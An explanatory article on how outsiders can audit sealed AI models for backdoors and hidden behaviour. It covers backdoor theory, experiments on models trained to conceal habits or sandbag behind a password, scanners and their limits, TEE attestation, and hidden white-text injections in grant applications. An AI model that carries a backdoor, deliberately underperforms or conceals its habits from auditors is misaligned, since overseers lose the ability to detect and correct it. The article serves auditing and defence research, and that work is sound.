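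Later papers extend the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* covers language models but depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, again assuming that a certain computational problem is hard to solve.

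Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, a common method, would usually leave detectable traces. A recipient may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the results. This can cancel a small trigger, but a provider that knows how much noise to expect can use a larger one. Another option is to verify the training itself, using random numbers that the provider didn't choose. That requires information about how the provider made the model, which Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have. They say white-box access is necessary for rigour but not sufficient, so the two papers are compatible.

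### Auditors with and without the weights

Recent experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what is hidden. Queries can be enough when a fault affects many ordinary inputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted relationships in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations. It found the planted relationship in all 12 runs with queries alone and in all 27 runs where it also had the weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

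One of the networks understated the risk for women farmers over 65, because many of their deaths were missing from its training records. The auditor found the problem in all six runs, although these women made up only about 4% of patients. This is encouraging for a hospital with a sealed risk calculator, but the networks had at most 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, and none had a rare trigger.

Language models are harder to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits each and not to admit it. One habit was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the habit in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. It had a second AI write many passages of plain text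 for the model to continue.

On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools, which use the model's internal values, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the white-box tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. They often produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to interpret, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that white-box tools helped an auditor guess models' secrets, but less than the best black-box methods did.

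The recipient of a sealed model may not be able to use those methods either. The most successful ones supply the first words of the model's reply or bypass the chat format. If the provider's software accepts only ordinary messages, an auditor is limited to the kind of access with which 35.5% of the habits were found.

Models that deliberately perform badly in tests were harder still to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities in some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours testing the models with queries and with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. It classified one of the five correctly, whereas guessing would have averaged two or three. The two models that hid their abilities had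 learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly flagged one of these two as deceptive, but harmless habits such as using double negatives also triggered them.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both deceptive models. It also improved some honest ones, so it was better for restoring hidden abilities than for identifying deceptive models. A recipient with access to fine-tuning could restore abilities this way without seeing the weights.

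Access to the model makes the clearest difference for detecting backdoors with rare triggers. Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files, gets a model to repeat fragments of the data used to plant its backdoor, and these often include the trigger. The scanner then checks whether a fragment draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes the model's answer unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner works less well when the hidden response varies, and Microsoft recommends it as only one of several defences.

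A newer method doesn't require the model to have memorised its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking by how near the top it placed groups related to the trigger, where 1 is perfect. The ranking for a reconstruction of a sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, and the rankings for two other backdoored models scored about 0.9. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups that resembled the triggers, and an auditor who knew nothing about a backdoor might not have any such groups.

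Detecting a trigger when it arrives is easier than finding it in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes separated triggered inputs from normal ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing. More complicated triggers can defeat such methods. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that on one such trigger, two detectors based on the model's internal values did little better than chance, while a method that didn't depend on those values was almost perfect. On a sealed server, the provider would have to install the detector, which gives the recipient little protection if the provider planted the backdoor.

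### Why providers keep their models closed

Providers have good reasons not to let every customer run such a scanner. Anyone who can scan the files can copy them, so each customer with access adds to the risk that the weights will leak. A leak can destroy the value of a model that was expensive to train, and it can let others misuse the model. Access to the weights also helps attackers find inputs that defeat safeguards, as Skyld AI's researchers did with Google's nudity filter.

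Public agencies may have their own reason to hide how a model works. If applicants for research grants knew exactly how it scored proposals, they could write to suit the model instead of proposing better research.

Casper and colleagues add that developers may have less respectable motives for resisting a thorough audit, which could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the developer to lawsuits. They also point out that developers already trust employees with their secrets, although competitors regularly try to hire those employees. An auditor bound by similar rules need not be a greater risk. A provider can therefore have good reasons to refuse its customers access and still allow one independent auditor to examine the model.

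### Checking a model without handing it over

There are several ways to examine a model without releasing it, and each requires the recipient to trust someone:

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | Whom the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tests inside a TEE, with signed results | Which model took which tests, and that nobody changed the results | The chip maker, the machine's owner and whoever chose the tests |
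| Access for an auditor at the provider's site | The auditor's findings about the model and how the provider made it | The auditor, and the provider's word that it ships the same model |
| A signed record of each decision | Which model, instructions and document produced a result | The chip maker, the machine's owner and whoever keeps the list of approved versions |

Schnabl and colleagues proposed the first arrangement in 2025 under the name "attestable audits". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes it as running the auditor's tests on the provider's model inside a TEE, which signs the results together with measurements of both. A hospital can then check that the result applies to its own copy if both reports include a hash of the weights. The provider could keep its weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor could keep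 its tests secret so that the provider couldn't train the model to pass them.

The signature proves that the model passed those tests, but they may not have been good tests. A benchmark run in a TEE is still a black-box audit and would probably miss a rare trigger. The auditor could also run a white-box scanner there, but would have to restrict the scanner's output. Casper and colleagues warn that some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and the values they multiply, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

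It also matters who hosts the machine, because TEE.fail showed that the owner of a current Intel server can forge its attestation. A provider that hosts the audit could sign results for tests that never took place, while an auditor that hosts it could take the provider's weights. A site that neither party controls would reduce both risks.

For the second arrangement, Casper and colleagues describe several levels of access. Auditors can work remotely through an interface that runs their analysis on the weights but doesn't let them copy them. They can also develop tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. If they need unrestricted access, they can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts, confidentiality rules and bans on conflicts of interest would bind them, as in financial auditing.

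This arrangement allows the deepest examination, which can include training data and internal documents. But a hospital learns only what the auditor reports. It also needs evidence that the model examined in the secure room is the same as the one on its own server. The auditor can provide this by publishing a hash of the weights it examined, which the hospital can compare with the hash in its server's attestation report.

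Bicakci's own proposal, from April 2026, is for an agency that uses a language model to help score research grants. Suppose an applicant gets a low score and suspects that someone altered the application or used the wrong scoring rules. For each application, software inside a TEE would sign a record containing:

- hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up text that the model received
- a measurement of the model, scoring rules and instructions
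- the model's output, with its hash and the time

An appeals board could compare the first hash with the applicant's own file and the measurement with a public list of approved versions. If someone had changed the score afterwards, the signature would no longer match. The board could check all this without seeing the weights or the scoring rules.

Applicants may hide instructions to the model in their files, for example in white text on a white background, so the clean-up software removes hidden text and records anything suspicious. This happens outside the TEE, so the board also has to check that the agency followed its published rules and didn't remove legitimate content from the application.

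Bicakci cautions that the record doesn't show that a score was fair, because a biased model with bad rules would still produce valid records. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent body to keep it. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a program ran correctly without revealing its secrets. They would remove the need to trust the chip, but they are still too slow for large language models.

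The proposal underestimates the risk of forged attestation. Bicakci suggests that attackers with the resources of a state might be able to forge it, but TEE.fail required only cheap equipment. An agency that runs its own server could forge the records meant to be used to hold it to account, so an appeals board that doesn't trust the agency would want the server in someone else's building.
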